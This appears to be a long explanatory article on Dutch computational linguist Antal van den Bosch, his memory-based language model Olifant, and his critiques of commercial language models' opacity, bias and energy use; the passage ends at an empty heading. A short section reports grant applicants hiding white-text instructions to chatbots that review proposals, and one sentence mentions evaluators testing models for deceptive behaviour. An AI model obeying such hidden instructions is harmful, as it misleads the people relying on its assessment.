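# Antal van den Bosch on the risks of large language models

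## Who is Antal van den Bosch, and how does his kind of language model work?

Antal van den Bosch (born in 1969) is a Dutch computational linguist and a professor at Utrecht University. Since the 2000s, he has worked on programs that predict the next word of a text. Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to do the same thing on a much greater scale, using large amounts of text. A program that can predict the next word can also write. Van den Bosch has publicly warned about these models' false and biased output, the secrecy of the commercial ones, their energy use, and the power of the few foreign companies that make them.

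He has also worked on an alternative called Olifant (Dutch for "elephant"), a memory-based language model that he and four colleagues described in October 2025. It stores its training examples and predicts the next word from the stored examples most like the current text.

### Career

Van den Bosch studied computational linguistics in Tilburg and took a doctorate in computer science at Maastricht in 1997. For his thesis, he trained computers to pronounce unfamiliar written words using different linguistic theories. The computers did better with less theory, he recalled in *Taal in Uitvoering*, his inaugural lecture at Radboud University in Nijmegen in November 2012. Much of his later research followed from that result. He repeatedly removed hand-made grammatical categories from language programs and tested whether the programs got worse.

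Back in Tilburg, he and Walter Daelemans of Antwerp developed a method they called memory-based language processing, in which a program handles a new case by finding similar cases it has stored. Between 2006 and 2011 van den Bosch applied the method to word prediction in *WOPR* (short for "word predictor"), the forerunner of Olifant. He was building language models of a kind more than a decade before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

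From 2017 he directed the Meertens Institute, which studies Dutch language and culture. In 2020 he also took up a special chair in Amsterdam, which UvA (2020) described as covering "AI for language, and language for AI". His Utrecht chair, in Language, Communication and Computation, began on 1 September 2022 (Centre for Digital Humanities, *Antal van den Bosch appointed Professor of Language, Communication and Computation*). On 1 July 2023 he joined the executive board of the Dutch Research Council (NWO), the national research funder, and became chair of its social sciences and humanities domain (Centre for Digital Humanities, *Antal van den Bosch new chair Domain SSH*, 2023).

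He has probably left that board since. His Utrecht University staff page, *Prof. dr. Antal van den Bosch*, listed him in mid-2026 as a professor and vice dean on the faculty board and did not mention NWO. *Antal van den Bosch*, an undated biography from the European think tank FEPS, does mention the research council. Another undated profile, from the Centre for Digital Humanities, lists him as an Amazon Scholar, a position for academics who do research for Amazon alongside their university work. He may no longer hold that position, but it may be relevant to his criticism of large technology companies.

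All this makes him an authority on how word prediction works. He has less of a record of his own on law, markets and public policy, which he has mostly written about with others.

### Predicting the next token

Van den Bosch began his 2012 lecture by saying, one word at a time, "U weet wat ik ga zeggen" ("You know what I am going to say"). He then went through the predictions of a simple computer model that had processed four billion words of Dutch. After "U", several thousand words were possible, and "weet" ranked sixth. After "U weet", the model had 110 candidates, with "wat" in eighth place. After "U weet wat", it had only twelve, with "ik" in sixth place. "Ga" ranked ninth among a few dozen options. For the last word, "zeggen" (say) ranked second, behind "doen" (do).

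Every word was on the list, but none was at the top. At each step, a language model outputs a list like this, with a probability for each candidate. In symbols, the model estimates P(w₀ | w₋ₙ … w₋₁), the probability of the next word w₀ given the n words before it. To write a text, the program picks a candidate from the list, adds it to the end of the text, and makes a new list for the longer text. Present-day models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the tokenizer that Olifant shares with OpenAI's GPT-2 splits "synthesized" into "synthes" and "ized".

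Today's leading models compute the probabilities with a transformer, a type of neural network containing millions or billions of numerical weights that start out as random values. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The training program then calculates an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After a great many such steps, the predictions become good. By then, what the network has learned from any one sentence is spread over the weights and mixed with what it learned from all the others.

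A memory-based model has no such weights to adjust. It trains by reading the text once and storing it as examples, each consisting of a few tokens of context and the token that followed. In *Memory-based Language Models*, the paper on Olifant, van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues (2025) write that "the model is quite literally the data". The amount of text therefore determines Olifant's size and training time, whereas the developer of a transformer chooses all three separately.

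### A small example

A simple example model stores four phrases, "it went well", "she went home", "he went home" and "it was cold", while a real model stores millions or billions. In each phrase, the first two words are the context and the third is the word to predict. Someone now types "they went".

The program compares "they went" with each stored context, position by position. A position that matches adds nothing to the distance, and a position that differs adds a penalty:

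Δ(X, Y) = Σ wᵢ δ(xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here X is the new context and Y is a stored one. δ is 0 if both have the same word at position i and 1 if they don't, and wᵢ is the importance of that position. Olifant measures importance by the gain ratio, which is how much the word at that position reduces uncertainty about the next word, divided by how varied the words at that position are.

In the four phrases, the uncertainty about the next word is 1.5 bits. The last context word ("went" or "was") removes 0.81 bits of it and has a variety of 0.81 bits, so its importance is 1. The word before that ("it", "she" or "he") removes 1 bit but has a variety of 1.5 bits, so its importance is 0.67. Without dividing by variety, the earlier word would seem more important only because it takes more different values.

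| Stored context | Next word | "went" matches? | "they" matches? | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it went | well | yes | no | 0.67 |
| she went | home | yes | no | 0.67 |
| he went | home | yes | no | 0.67 |
| it was | cold | no | no | 1.67 |

Three stored contexts tie for nearest, and the program uses all three. Two lead to "home" and one to "well", so "home" gets a probability of two thirds and "well" one third. "Cold" gets zero. "Away" also gets zero because no stored example contains it, even though "they went away" is good English. If the person had typed "it went", the first phrase would have matched exactly, at distance 0, and "well" would have been the only candidate.

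Comparing a new context with every stored example would take far too long with realistic amounts of text, so Olifant keeps its examples in a tree. The first level branches on the last context word, the second on the word before it, and so on. For "they went", the program follows the branch for "went" without checking "it was cold".

Van den Bosch and colleagues tested three ways of searching this tree. IB1-IG looks for the true nearest neighbours and is the slowest. TRIBL2 follows the branches as far as they match, then compares only the examples in the part of the tree it has reached. IGTree only follows the branches and returns the counts at the last match. It also discards about 95% of the tree, the parts that would rarely change the answer.

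The largest practical difference between Olifant and a transformer is the length of the context. Olifant uses the last four tokens, while even GPT-2, from 2019, could use 1,024. Transformers also have a mechanism called attention, which weights the earlier tokens by their relevance to the next one. A name from three paragraphs back can affect a transformer's prediction but not Olifant's. This is a large part of why Olifant, in its present form, only approaches GPT-2 at predicting the next token.

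### Truth and traceability

Nothing in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. Even if "she went home" and "he went home" were accurate reports about real people, the new sentence "they went home" would be good English but could be false, because the people it refers to may have gone to the cinema. The program has counted which words follow "went", but it has no record of who went where. Larger models make false statements in the same general way, and people often call these statements hallucinations when the models present them as fact.

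False or hateful sentences in the training text cause a separate problem, since the program stores and counts them like any others. In an interview with the journalist Anne van den Dool, published in *Van forensisch onderzoek tot taalmachinetrends* (van den Dool, 2021), Van den Bosch described this as "garbage in, garbage out" and called it perhaps the biggest problem with such systems. He explained that a computer answers on the basis of all the texts people have fed it, and some of those may be racist.

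The same is true of a transformer's basic training, which rewards agreement with the text rather than with the facts. Companies add other things, for example further training on human judgements or a search engine that the model can consult. These can make true answers more likely, but they are not part of next-token prediction, and a memory-based model could use a search engine too.

The two designs differ most in what one can find out about a prediction afterwards. In the small example, anyone can see the three phrases that led the program to choose "home". Van den Bosch and colleagues show the same with a real case. They gave Olifant the words "membrane was synthesized", which were followed by "through" in the test text. Olifant predicted "by". The program's output showed that it had found 20 equally near examples, all of which matched only on the two pieces of "synthesized". Most of them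 continued with "by", and none with "through". Tracing the prediction did not prevent the mistake, but it showed that Olifant had made it because it had no fitting example about membranes in storage.

A transformer does not produce a list of the training texts behind a prediction. It computes each prediction from all its weights together, so researchers have to estimate which texts were responsible.

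Olifant's advantage here is limited in two ways. Tracing leads to a stored example of a few tokens, not to the book or web page it came from. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out that developers could close this gap by attaching a source label to every example. IGTree, the fastest version, is also less transparent, because it has discarded so many examples that it can show only the counts and how far the match went.

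### Models and applications

Van den Bosch's criticism of commercial AI is largely about foundation models, which are general models that developers build applications on. ChatGPT is one such application. Tilburg University's explanation of the chatbot places a large language model "at the heart of ChatGPT", and that model is one of OpenAI's GPT series. OpenAI has added a chat window, a way to keep earlier messages available so that users can ask follow-up questions, and rules about what the chatbot should refuse. Other companies can build their own products on the same model.

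Van den Bosch had already described a modest version of this arrangement in his 2012 lecture. One model of Dutch word sequences could both correct spelling and complete words on a phone, which saved at least 40% of keystrokes in experiments. In the Dutch government's 1963 speech from the throne, he found "wetenschapelijk", which should have a double p. The model used the words on either side to generate seven candidates. One was "wetenschappelijk", so close to the misspelling that it was almost certainly the word the writer had meant. He and his colleagues put this method into a free spelling checker, Valkuil.net. He said that, with some changes, the model could also help with translation.

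When several applications share a model, they can share its faults. If the training text had contained the misspelling "wetenschapelijk" often enough, the phone and the spelling checker would both have suggested it. Users can try out an application, but that reveals little about the model's training text or weights. A company that rents access to someone else's model often knows little more about them than its users do.

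### When he has spoken about risks

Van den Bosch wrote much of his published work on the subject with others, mainly Fabian Ferrari and José van Dijck, who study digital media and platforms at Utrecht. The 2021 interview, which is fairly relaxed in tone, is the clearest record of warnings that are his alone. He told van den Dool that he had seen several waves of excitement about AI come and go, and that a supposedly new technique is often an old one with much more data.

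- **October 2021:** the interview with van den Dool, in a Dutch trade journal for information professionals. Besides the point about training text, he said that not everyone who uses AI systems can question them critically, so that more regulation might be necessary. He called AI weapons a very bad idea.
- **8 September 2022:** an expert comment in the media on why AI did not yet have a good enough command of Dutch, which Utrecht University lists among his press appearances.
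- **2023:** a commentary with Ferrari and van Dijck on who controls foundation models, and a longer article by the same three, *Observe, inspect, modify*, which appeared online that year and in a journal issue in May 2025. A briefing for a Dutch ministry, with advice on transparency, also dates from 2023.
- **June 2024:** an interview with SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, under the title "AI lets scientists work magic with language". The Centre for Digital Humanities' *SURF interview* (2024) gives the subjects as his career, the future of AI and GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that SURF is helping to build. Risks are not among them.
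- **October 2025:** the Olifant paper, with Ainhoa Risco Patón, Teun Buijse, Peter Berck and Maarten van Gompel, which presents memory-based models as a more transparent and less energy-hungry alternative to transformers.

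## Why does he want commercial language models opened to inspection?

Companies keep much of the training data and methods behind their language models secret. Van den Bosch, Fabian Ferrari and José van Dijck argue that this stops researchers and regulators from testing the models properly. They made this case to the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy in a 2023 technical briefing. By the government's count, more than 1.5 million Dutch people were then using generative AI, programs that produce text, images or sound.

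According to Utrecht University's *University of Utrecht researchers advise government on generative AI* (2023), the three warned of misinformation, discriminatory output and privacy violations. They thought users were especially vulnerable because no rules covered how companies produce the underlying models.

The demand for inspection comes from texts the three wrote together, and no statement of it by van den Bosch alone has turned up. In his 2021 interview with van den Dool, he suggested a more technical response to racist and hateful training text, saying that an important next step for AI was to recognise sarcasm, particular emotions and toxicity. A developer could use such a program to clean up the training text, but outsiders would still have to take the developer's word for the result.

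### False output

SIDN's *A Dutch language assistant you can trust* gives an example of a plausible but false answer. An AI language assistant explained the Dutch expression "van haver tot gort" (literally "from oats to pearl barley") as a metaphor for knowing everything about a person. The expression began as "van avere tot avere" ("from forefather to forefather") and had nothing to do with grain. When "aver", an old word for a kinsman, fell out of use, people replaced it with the familiar "haver". The correct explanation was easy to find online.

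Models have improved greatly since 2023, but they still do this. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer. Of the questions the model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

The resulting rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose two models each fail on 40 questions out of 100. The first, with a rate of 60%, gives 24 wrong answers and declines to answer 16 times, while the second, with a rate of 5%, gives two wrong answers and declines 38 times. Both answer the same number of questions correctly, but the second is far less likely to mislead someone.

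Developers can lower the rate, for example by rewarding a model during training for admitting that it does not know.

### Discriminatory output

The evidence on bias is less exact. Univers' *ChatGPT is biased*, an interview about a Dutch master's thesis on gender and professions, summarizes the finding in its headline as "Men are doctors, women are beauticians". One master's thesis cannot establish how common such stereotypes are across models, but the interview helps explain why they persist. The interviewee says that companies correct a great deal by hand, but that the model learns from existing texts.

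The mix of texts also matters to Dutch users because the data tend to reflect an Anglocentric worldview, according to The Low Countries, a magazine about Flanders and the Netherlands. The magazine calls this particularly undesirable on subjects such as politics and gender relations. A chatbot could write perfect Dutch and still treat American political divisions as the norm.

### Privacy and the research council's ban

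Text typed into a commercial chatbot normally goes to the company's computers. In January 2024, while van den Bosch sat on its executive board, the Dutch Research Council (NWO) provisionally barred referees, juries and committee members from using generative AI to assess grant proposals. Uploading a proposal could breach its confidentiality, according to Folia's *Dutch Research Council bans use of AI by reviewers* (2024). Scientists could still use AI in their own work if they were open about it and checked the results.

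"This is where we draw the line," Van den Bosch said on the council's website. He added that the council saw great opportunities for AI research and the use of AI across science, and he called the technology's problematic aspects a scientific challenge too. He was speaking for the council, so the ban is weak evidence of his personal views, but the enthusiasm fits his career building AI systems.

NWO made the ban permanent in January 2025. By then it had added a second reason, that AI assessments may be unreliable, according to Erasmus Magazine's *No ChatGPT if you work for NWO* (2025). Applicants may use AI, but NWO warns them about fabricated references, embedded biases and plagiarism.

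In 2026 NWO went further and required reviewers to confirm formally that they had not used AI. It also banned applicants from hiding instructions to chatbots in their proposals, for example in white text on a white background. The council has no reliable way to catch offenders, and Bergshoeff reports in *NWO bans hidden AI instructions in grant applications* that it does not trust AI detection software. A spokesperson said that NWO might later explore using AI in assessment.

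Confidentiality does not strictly require a total ban. The European Research Council (ERC) also forbids uploading proposals, but lets reviewers use AI to polish the language of their reports if they share no proposal content. The Swiss national funder, SNSF, lets reviewers use AI as an aid if they protect the confidential data, according to its *New guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence in peer reviews*. A reviewer could protect the data by running a downloadable model on their own computer. Inspecting a company's training data would not keep an uploaded proposal secret.

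### Why testing from outside is not enough

Artificial Analysis measures language models' false answers without seeing their training data, and outsiders can count stereotypes the same way. Why, then, do researchers need to inspect the models themselves?

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for 1,000 short stories about a doctor, and the doctor is a man in 800 of them. Perhaps 80% of the doctors in the training text were men, or perhaps only 60% were and the model exaggerated the pattern. Or the text may have been balanced, and the company may have introduced the slant later, when it trained the model on human judgements. The researcher cannot tell from the stories which of these happened, and so cannot tell whether the company needs to change the text, the training method or the instructions to the human judges.

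Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch applied this kind of worry to knowledge in general in *Foundation models and the privatization of public knowledge* (2023), a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A 2023 summary with the same title sets out their reasoning. It was published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme in which van Dijck is a principal investigator.

They point out that private companies own the large models that increasingly affect how people produce knowledge. OpenAI began as a non-profit but had partly become a capped-profit company, with Microsoft as a major investor. For models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, some information about the training data was available, but the exact composition and sources were not. Without these details, scientists cannot inspect a model thoroughly, test it properly or replicate it by rebuilding it from the same data with the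 same procedure to see whether the results hold. Science normally relies on such checks. The three conclude that the integrity of public knowledge is at risk if people base it on models that nobody outside the company can check.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that keeping models secret damages public knowledge. A historian who uses a chatbot to find a document can still read the document. The argument is much stronger when people use the output itself as evidence or study the model itself. A linguist who publishes a finding about GPT-4 without knowing its training data may only be reporting what was in that data.

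The commentary calls for models that are both "open", meaning that outsiders can inspect them in detail and replicate them, and "public", meaning that society treats them as a utility available to everyone. A model can be one without the other. A company could publish every file of a model so large that only a few organisations can afford to run it, making it open but hardly public. A government could offer every citizen a free chatbot and keep its training data secret. Inspection therefore meets only the first demand. The three told the ministry that the state would have to invest in alternatives to meet the second.

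They also wanted technical safeguards, legal measures and better AI literacy among citizens. The call for AI literacy follows van den Bosch's remark in 2021 that many users cannot question these systems critically.

### Observe, inspect, modify

At the time of the ministry briefing, European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Its drafts required transparency, but the three complained that lawmakers had not specified which technical details companies must make accessible, or to whom. The three wanted independent researchers to have access to clearly defined layers of information.

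They developed this argument in *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023), which proposes three conditions for governing generative AI. Ferrari returned to the conditions as sole author in a chapter of *Governing the Digital Society* (2025). The examples from the AI Act below come from that chapter, which discusses drafts of the law up to January 2024.

**Industrial observability** means that regulators and researchers can track which applications run on which foundation models, and which companies supply the computing power. (Ferrari's chapter calls it "analytical" observability.) The AI Act shows why they have to keep watching. The European Commission's first proposal, in April 2021, had no explicit provisions for generative AI. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers had to add rules for the makers of general-purpose models, because a law that covered only finished applications would have missed the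 models those applications share.

**Public inspectability** requires developers to give outsiders access to the parts of a model. As an example, Ferrari cites the AI Act's duty to publish summaries of the copyrighted data used for training. He thought the draft was too vague because it did not distinguish between the kinds of information an inspector needs.

**Technical modifiability** means that developers, and companies that adapt a model, can change it to serve public values, and that regulators can require them to. Ferrari cites the European Parliament's 2023 text, which would have required developers to train their models with adequate safeguards against illegal content. The text did not explain how to enforce this.

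Together, the three worked out which parts of a model an inspector should be able to see. The last column of the table follows Ferrari's chapter.

| Part of the model | What the inspector examines | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data of the foundation model | Text, images or video | The developer, before training |
| Data for fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use) | Texts, example dialogues, labels | The company that adapts the model |
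| Design of the neural network | A configuration file | Mainly the developer, before training |
| Trained model | A file with all the weights | The developer, by training again |
| Programs for training and producing output | Computer code | The developer, or anyone training from scratch |

An inspector looking into the case of the 800 male doctors would need the first two rows. The weights alone would be little help, because nobody can tell from them how many doctors in the training text were men. A downloadable model may therefore still fall short of what the three call open. According to Ferrari, for example, Meta released its LLaMA models with pointers to the training data but often left out how it had selected and processed the data.

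The three conditions depend on each other. A regulator who knows that hundreds of products share one model can do little if nobody may examine it, and finding a fault is of limited use if nobody can correct it. Each condition is a matter of degree, according to the article's introduction, republished in AlgoSoc's *Observe, inspect, modify* (2023). A model can be more or less inspectable, so a government can negotiate over how much access it wants. The article presents this as a practical alternative to treating AI as a mysterious force that threatens humanity's existence.

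### How much companies disclose now

The AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires them to publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also give information to companies that build on their models, and keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. Article 92 allows the Commission to request access to a model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

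This addresses much of the 2023 complaint. The law now specifies what developers must document and who may ask for it. But developers give the detailed information to regulators and only a summary to the public. Under these articles, a university researcher who wants to count the doctors in the training text has no general right to see that text.

Separately from the law, the European Open Source AI Index tracks how open generative AI systems are. Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld of Radboud University in Nijmegen launched it in 2023. They score each system on 14 indicators instead of simply calling it open or closed, much as the three Utrecht authors recommend. Radboud University's *How open is generative AI?* describes the most commonly used systems as "by no means transparent". The index can show that a company has withheld its training data but cannot give anyone access to it.

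Some outsiders test models with the companies' cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have both worked with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety lab Apollo Research has tested models from both companies. Where such cooperation is voluntary, the company decides how much an evaluator may see. METR and Apollo have also concentrated on dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, so a Dutch user can learn little from their tests about everyday errors or discriminatory answers.

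### Competitors, misuse and the limits of inspection

Companies typically cite competition as their reason for keeping fine-tuning data secret, according to Ferrari. Openness can help a competitor. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built the models behind ChatGPT on it. The public also benefited, because researchers everywhere could study and improve the design. Still, a company that expects its next discovery to help a rival may well publish less.

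Misuse is a more serious objection to releasing whole models. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot take them back. Ferrari accepts that an open model without adequate safeguards may be no better than a closed model with good safeguards. His example is Alpaca, a model that Stanford took offline over safety concerns. Publishing all the training data could also expose any personal information it contains, which is one of the harms the three warned about.

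Both objections are much weaker against what the three requested in their briefing, which was access for independent researchers to defined layers of information. An inspector can examine training data under a duty of confidentiality without showing competitors how to build the model or giving criminals the model itself. Ferrari uses a scale from the AI researcher Irene Solaiman that runs from fully closed to fully open, with several kinds of limited access in between. Google showed that selective disclosure is possible when it named the databases it used to fine-tune PaLM for medical questions, which included more than 200,000 sets of questions and answers.

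However, inspection does not make a model's output true or fair. Olifant makes mistakes even though its predictions are traceable. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, reports that other models make false statements even with filters and web search. Reading every training document would not have prevented the invented story about oats and barley.

Bias is somewhat easier to trace to the data, but correcting it can be expensive. Before training, a developer can remove texts or mask words such as "he" and "she". Changing the data later means retraining the model, which is a major undertaking if the model is large. Inspectors would therefore do the most good if they saw the data before training, but the AI Act's public summary describes data that the developer has already used.

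## What does he say about energy use and dependence on a few companies?

Both concerns come from the computing power that leading language models need. Developers train and run these models on large numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The chips use a lot of electricity, and few companies can afford enough of them.

Van den Bosch, Ferrari and van Dijck linked AI's energy use to dependence on a few companies in a chapter of *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem*, a policy study by Bria, Ryan and colleagues (2024). They objected to "relentless computing", in which governments treat AI as an end in itself. They proposed "conditional computing" instead, in which public money for AI comes with conditions, such as clean electricity or open software. They also asked for research into kinds of AI that use less energy, including ones that rely on memory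 and ordinary processors (CPUs). Ten months later, van den Bosch and four other colleagues presented Olifant, which fits that description, so he had a professional interest in the request.

### How much energy does Olifant save?

Van den Bosch and colleagues trained Olifant on up to about five billion tokens of educational web pages. They had it predict 512,660 tokens of new text, one at a time, and compared it with GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar family of transformers from the research group EleutherAI. They ran all the models on CPUs, logged the electricity use with software, and converted it to emissions at the German average of 344 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

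| Model | CO2 equivalent per token | For the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Olifant, IGTree version | 0.026 mg | 13 g |
| Olifant, TRIBL2 version | 0.128 mg | 66 g |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.155 mg | 1.6 kg |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 5.221 mg | 2.7 kg |

TRIBL2 keeps all its stored examples, while IGTree, the fastest version, discards most of them. GPT-2 XL's emissions per token were about 25 times those of TRIBL2 and 120 times those of IGTree.

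The test put the GPT models at a disadvantage because it ran them without GPUs, which they normally use. When the researchers moved the smallest GPT-2 to a GPU, its electricity use fell by about two thirds. If GPT-2 XL's use fell by the same proportion, it would still emit about eight times as much as TRIBL2 and 40 times as much as IGTree. Commercial services save more electricity by processing many users' requests together, which the researchers did not test.

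Van den Bosch and colleagues measured a training run on 100 million tokens. It took about half an hour and emitted roughly 14 grams, or 140 grams per billion tokens. At that rate, training Olifant on 350 billion tokens would emit 49 kilograms. Training BLOOM, an open transformer with 176 billion weights, on the same number of tokens emitted an estimated 24.7 tonnes. That is about 500 times as much, although they put the difference "in the order of 1,000".

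Van den Bosch gave an online lecture on Olifant in February 2026. The announcement, University of Groningen's *Lecture + demo* (2026), also gives a factor of about 1,000, but for electricity, where it is too low. BLOOM's developers trained it in France, where nuclear power keeps emissions down, and the training used about 433,000 kilowatt-hours, according to a study of its footprint by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues. Olifant's 49 kilograms of emissions correspond to about 140 kilowatt-hours of German electricity, some 3,000 times less.

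But BLOOM is a poor comparison, because it is far larger than the models Olifant is likely to match. The computation needed to train a transformer grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of training tokens. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion weights, so training a model of that size on as much text as BLOOM would take about 3,700 kilowatt-hours. Olifant would reduce that by a factor of about 26. Compared with a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, the factor would be only about two. These figures are rough, but most of the factor of 1,000 seems to come from BLOOM's size.

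### What does Olifant give up?

The savings would matter more if Olifant predicted text as well as current models do, instead of only approaching GPT-2. To see how far more training text would take it, van den Bosch and colleagues fitted a formula to the results for TRIBL2 trained on a billion tokens or more:

accuracy = −0.396 + 0.0316 × ln(number of training tokens)

With five billion tokens of training text, this formula gives about 31% of next tokens predicted correctly. Every tenfold increase in training text adds about 7 percentage points, so a trillion tokens would give about 48%. However, the formula is based on five measurements. A formula fitted to all the researchers' measurements, including those from smaller training sets, gives only 39% for a trillion tokens. They do not know why accuracy started rising faster at around a billion tokens, or whether it will level off later.

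One of them, Ainhoa Risco Patón, had compared the same kinds of model in her Utrecht thesis, *Eco-friendly LLMs* (2025). She found that the transformers were more accurate but much slower and more polluting. IGTree predicted between 9% and 18% of tokens correctly, using almost no computation.

The researchers tried giving Olifant up to 16 words of context, but going beyond four tokens brought small gains at best. A sequence of 16 words rarely occurs twice, so most of the extra context matches nothing the model has stored. The researchers suggest recording which words occur earlier in a text without their exact positions, but they have not yet tested this.

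Olifant also needs a lot of memory. It runs on ordinary processors, but the largest available models need about 256 gigabytes of working memory, many times what a typical laptop has. A TRIBL2 model trained on two billion tokens takes up 93 gigabytes, and at that rate one trained on a trillion tokens would need tens of terabytes. Models that use IGTree instead need much less memory.

One result in the paper makes Olifant look better than it is. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so a lower score is better. IB1-IG and TRIBL2 score considerably better than the GPT models, but van den Bosch and colleagues left out every token to which a model had given zero probability, because a single one would make the perplexity infinite. After training on 5.5 billion tokens, TRIBL2 gave some probability to only 63% of the correct tokens, so its score excludes its worst predictions.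 The smallest GPT-2 gave some probability to all of them, so its score excludes none.

Olifant's predictions can be traced because it stores its training examples, which also lets it reproduce its training text accurately. The researchers gave it four tokens at a time from text it had trained on. TRIBL2 produced the correct next token 96% of the time when it had stored only that text, and 83% when the text was a small part of 100 million tokens. The researchers consider this an advantage. It could help someone who wants exact quotations, but it would be a problem if the training text contained private letters or copyrighted newspaper articles.

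Van den Bosch has kept working on Olifant. His profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists "green AI" among his interests and includes an online demonstration. But no 2026 paper with better results has turned up, and the 2025 paper leaves standard tests of language ability to future work. Olifant is good evidence that predicting text can take much less electricity, but it cannot yet replace the models people use.

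### Does AI have an energy problem?

Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, estimated in 2025 that AI systems could be drawing up to 23 gigawatts by the end of that year, more than the average electricity use of the Netherlands. He based the estimate on how many AI chips manufacturers could produce and how much power each chip draws, because technology companies publish little about how much of their electricity goes to AI. The result depends heavily on how intensively the companies use the chips. Secrecy is a problem here too, and Risco Patón also calls for more disclosure.

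Martijn Heck, a professor at Eindhoven University of Technology, argues that AI has no fundamental energy problem. His argument has some merit. A human brain can write a paragraph of Dutch on about 20 watts, so no law of physics makes a data centre necessary for the task. Engineers have a lot of room to make AI more efficient, and Olifant is one small example.

But the lack of a fundamental limit does not determine how much electricity AI will use in the next few years. If an answer takes a tenth of the electricity and people request twenty times as many answers, total use doubles. New data centres also need connections to the power grid, which is badly congested in the Netherlands. De Vries-Gao and Heck can both be right, since De Vries-Gao estimates present consumption and Heck is talking about what is possible.

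### Which alternatives did he and his colleagues ask for?

In their 2023 briefing to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, van den Bosch, Ferrari and van Dijck said that "a handful of commercial American and Chinese technology firms" dominated generative AI. They argued that regulation alone would not solve this, so investments in open and public alternatives were "indispensable". They called BLOOM promising. According to Utrecht University, they added that such models would continue to need state support, especially to compete with large technology companies, which have an advantage in computing infrastructure.

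An international group of researchers made BLOOM, for example, but they trained it on a French public supercomputer. Its successors would need newer and larger machines, and a state that paid for only one model would soon have an outdated one.

By December 2024 the three were more pessimistic about competing. The EU had allocated 2.1 billion euros to "AI factories", supercomputers that start-ups can use, and in their chapter they contrast this with the far larger sums that technology companies were spending. They thought Europe could not win by spending more. Much of the money could also end up with Nvidia, the American company that makes the leading AI chips.

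They proposed that Europe use its buying power. Their model was LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer that runs on hydropower and uses chips from Nvidia's American competitor AMD, which supports open-source software. They also wanted conditions on who uses public computers. The French company Mistral had experimented on Leonardo, a public European supercomputer, but later trained its model on Nvidia chips rented from an American cloud company.

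LUMI also shows the limits of this approach. A government can use its purchases to get cleaner electricity and more open software, but if it buys its chips from AMD instead of Nvidia, it still depends on an American company.

### GPT-NL

At the end of 2023, the research organisation TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute started building GPT-NL, a Dutch alternative to foreign language models, with 13.5 million euros from the Ministry of Economic Affairs. According to Computable, the model was meant to make the country less dependent on foreign technology companies, and its builders would also study its energy use. Van den Bosch discussed GPT-NL with SURF in 2024, but no assessment by him of the finished model has been found.

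The most original part of the project is how it obtained its training data. The builders agreed with NDP, the association of Dutch commercial news publishers, to use the publishers' archives in return for payment instead of copying newspapers from the web. In *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), TNO expected these archives to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text available for training. The publishers worried that users would get the model to reproduce their articles, so the builders added technical measures to prevent this, which would have been harder with a memory-based model.

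A publisher can leave the project, but the builders cannot remove its articles from a model they have already trained. They keep paying the publisher until they release a new version, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026).

According to a presentation by GPT-NL (2026), the model was trained in three passes through about 540 billion tokens, each taking around a month and a half on 88 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If every chip drew its maximum of 700 watts throughout, the chips used about 200,000 kilowatt-hours in total, roughly as much electricity as 80 Dutch households use in a year and less than half of what training BLOOM took. Training one modest national model is therefore not a large energy problem. For later training, there were only about 10,000 example instructions and answers, and the people writing them found the work difficult, according to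 the presentation.

The GPT-NL model that CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) announced in February 2026 was a test version for selected partners. Its builders planned a wider release for the second half of the year, and CENL's *KB becomes launching partner of GPT-NL* (2026) later gave the end of 2026 as the public release date.

There is little evidence so far of how good GPT-NL is. In TNO's progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), product manager Saskia Lensink said that it did better than older models such as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, on certain tasks, including summarising. The builders were pleased because they had much less money than OpenAI, but a civil servant choosing a program in 2026 would compare GPT-NL with the models of 2026.

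The first five pilots do make that kind of comparison. In one, TNO is testing whether GPT-NL improves the answers of Gem, a chatbot that nearly 30 municipalities use and that had almost 70,000 conversations in 2024. Another compares GPT-NL with the best model now used for HIP, a program that helps civil servants write understandable letters. Researchers at the NFI are training GPT-NL further on forensic data to see whether it sorts evidence better than their existing models.

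Uptake of GPT-NL outside the government and the project itself is still small. According to Computer Weekly, the Ministry of the Interior paid for three of the first five pilots, and TNO and the NFI provided the other two. The national library joined later, with a study of its copyright-free newspapers, books and magazines. Even TNO has a "Copilot, unless" policy, under which staff use Microsoft's AI assistant by default and GPT-NL for sensitive material.

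GPT-NL also falls short of what the three Utrecht researchers meant by open and public. Its builders promised to publish the freely usable training data and a description of the rest, which is more than most companies do. But they provide the weights only on request and charge for them, because the subsidy conditions require them to recover their running costs.

### Can such a small project reduce dependence?

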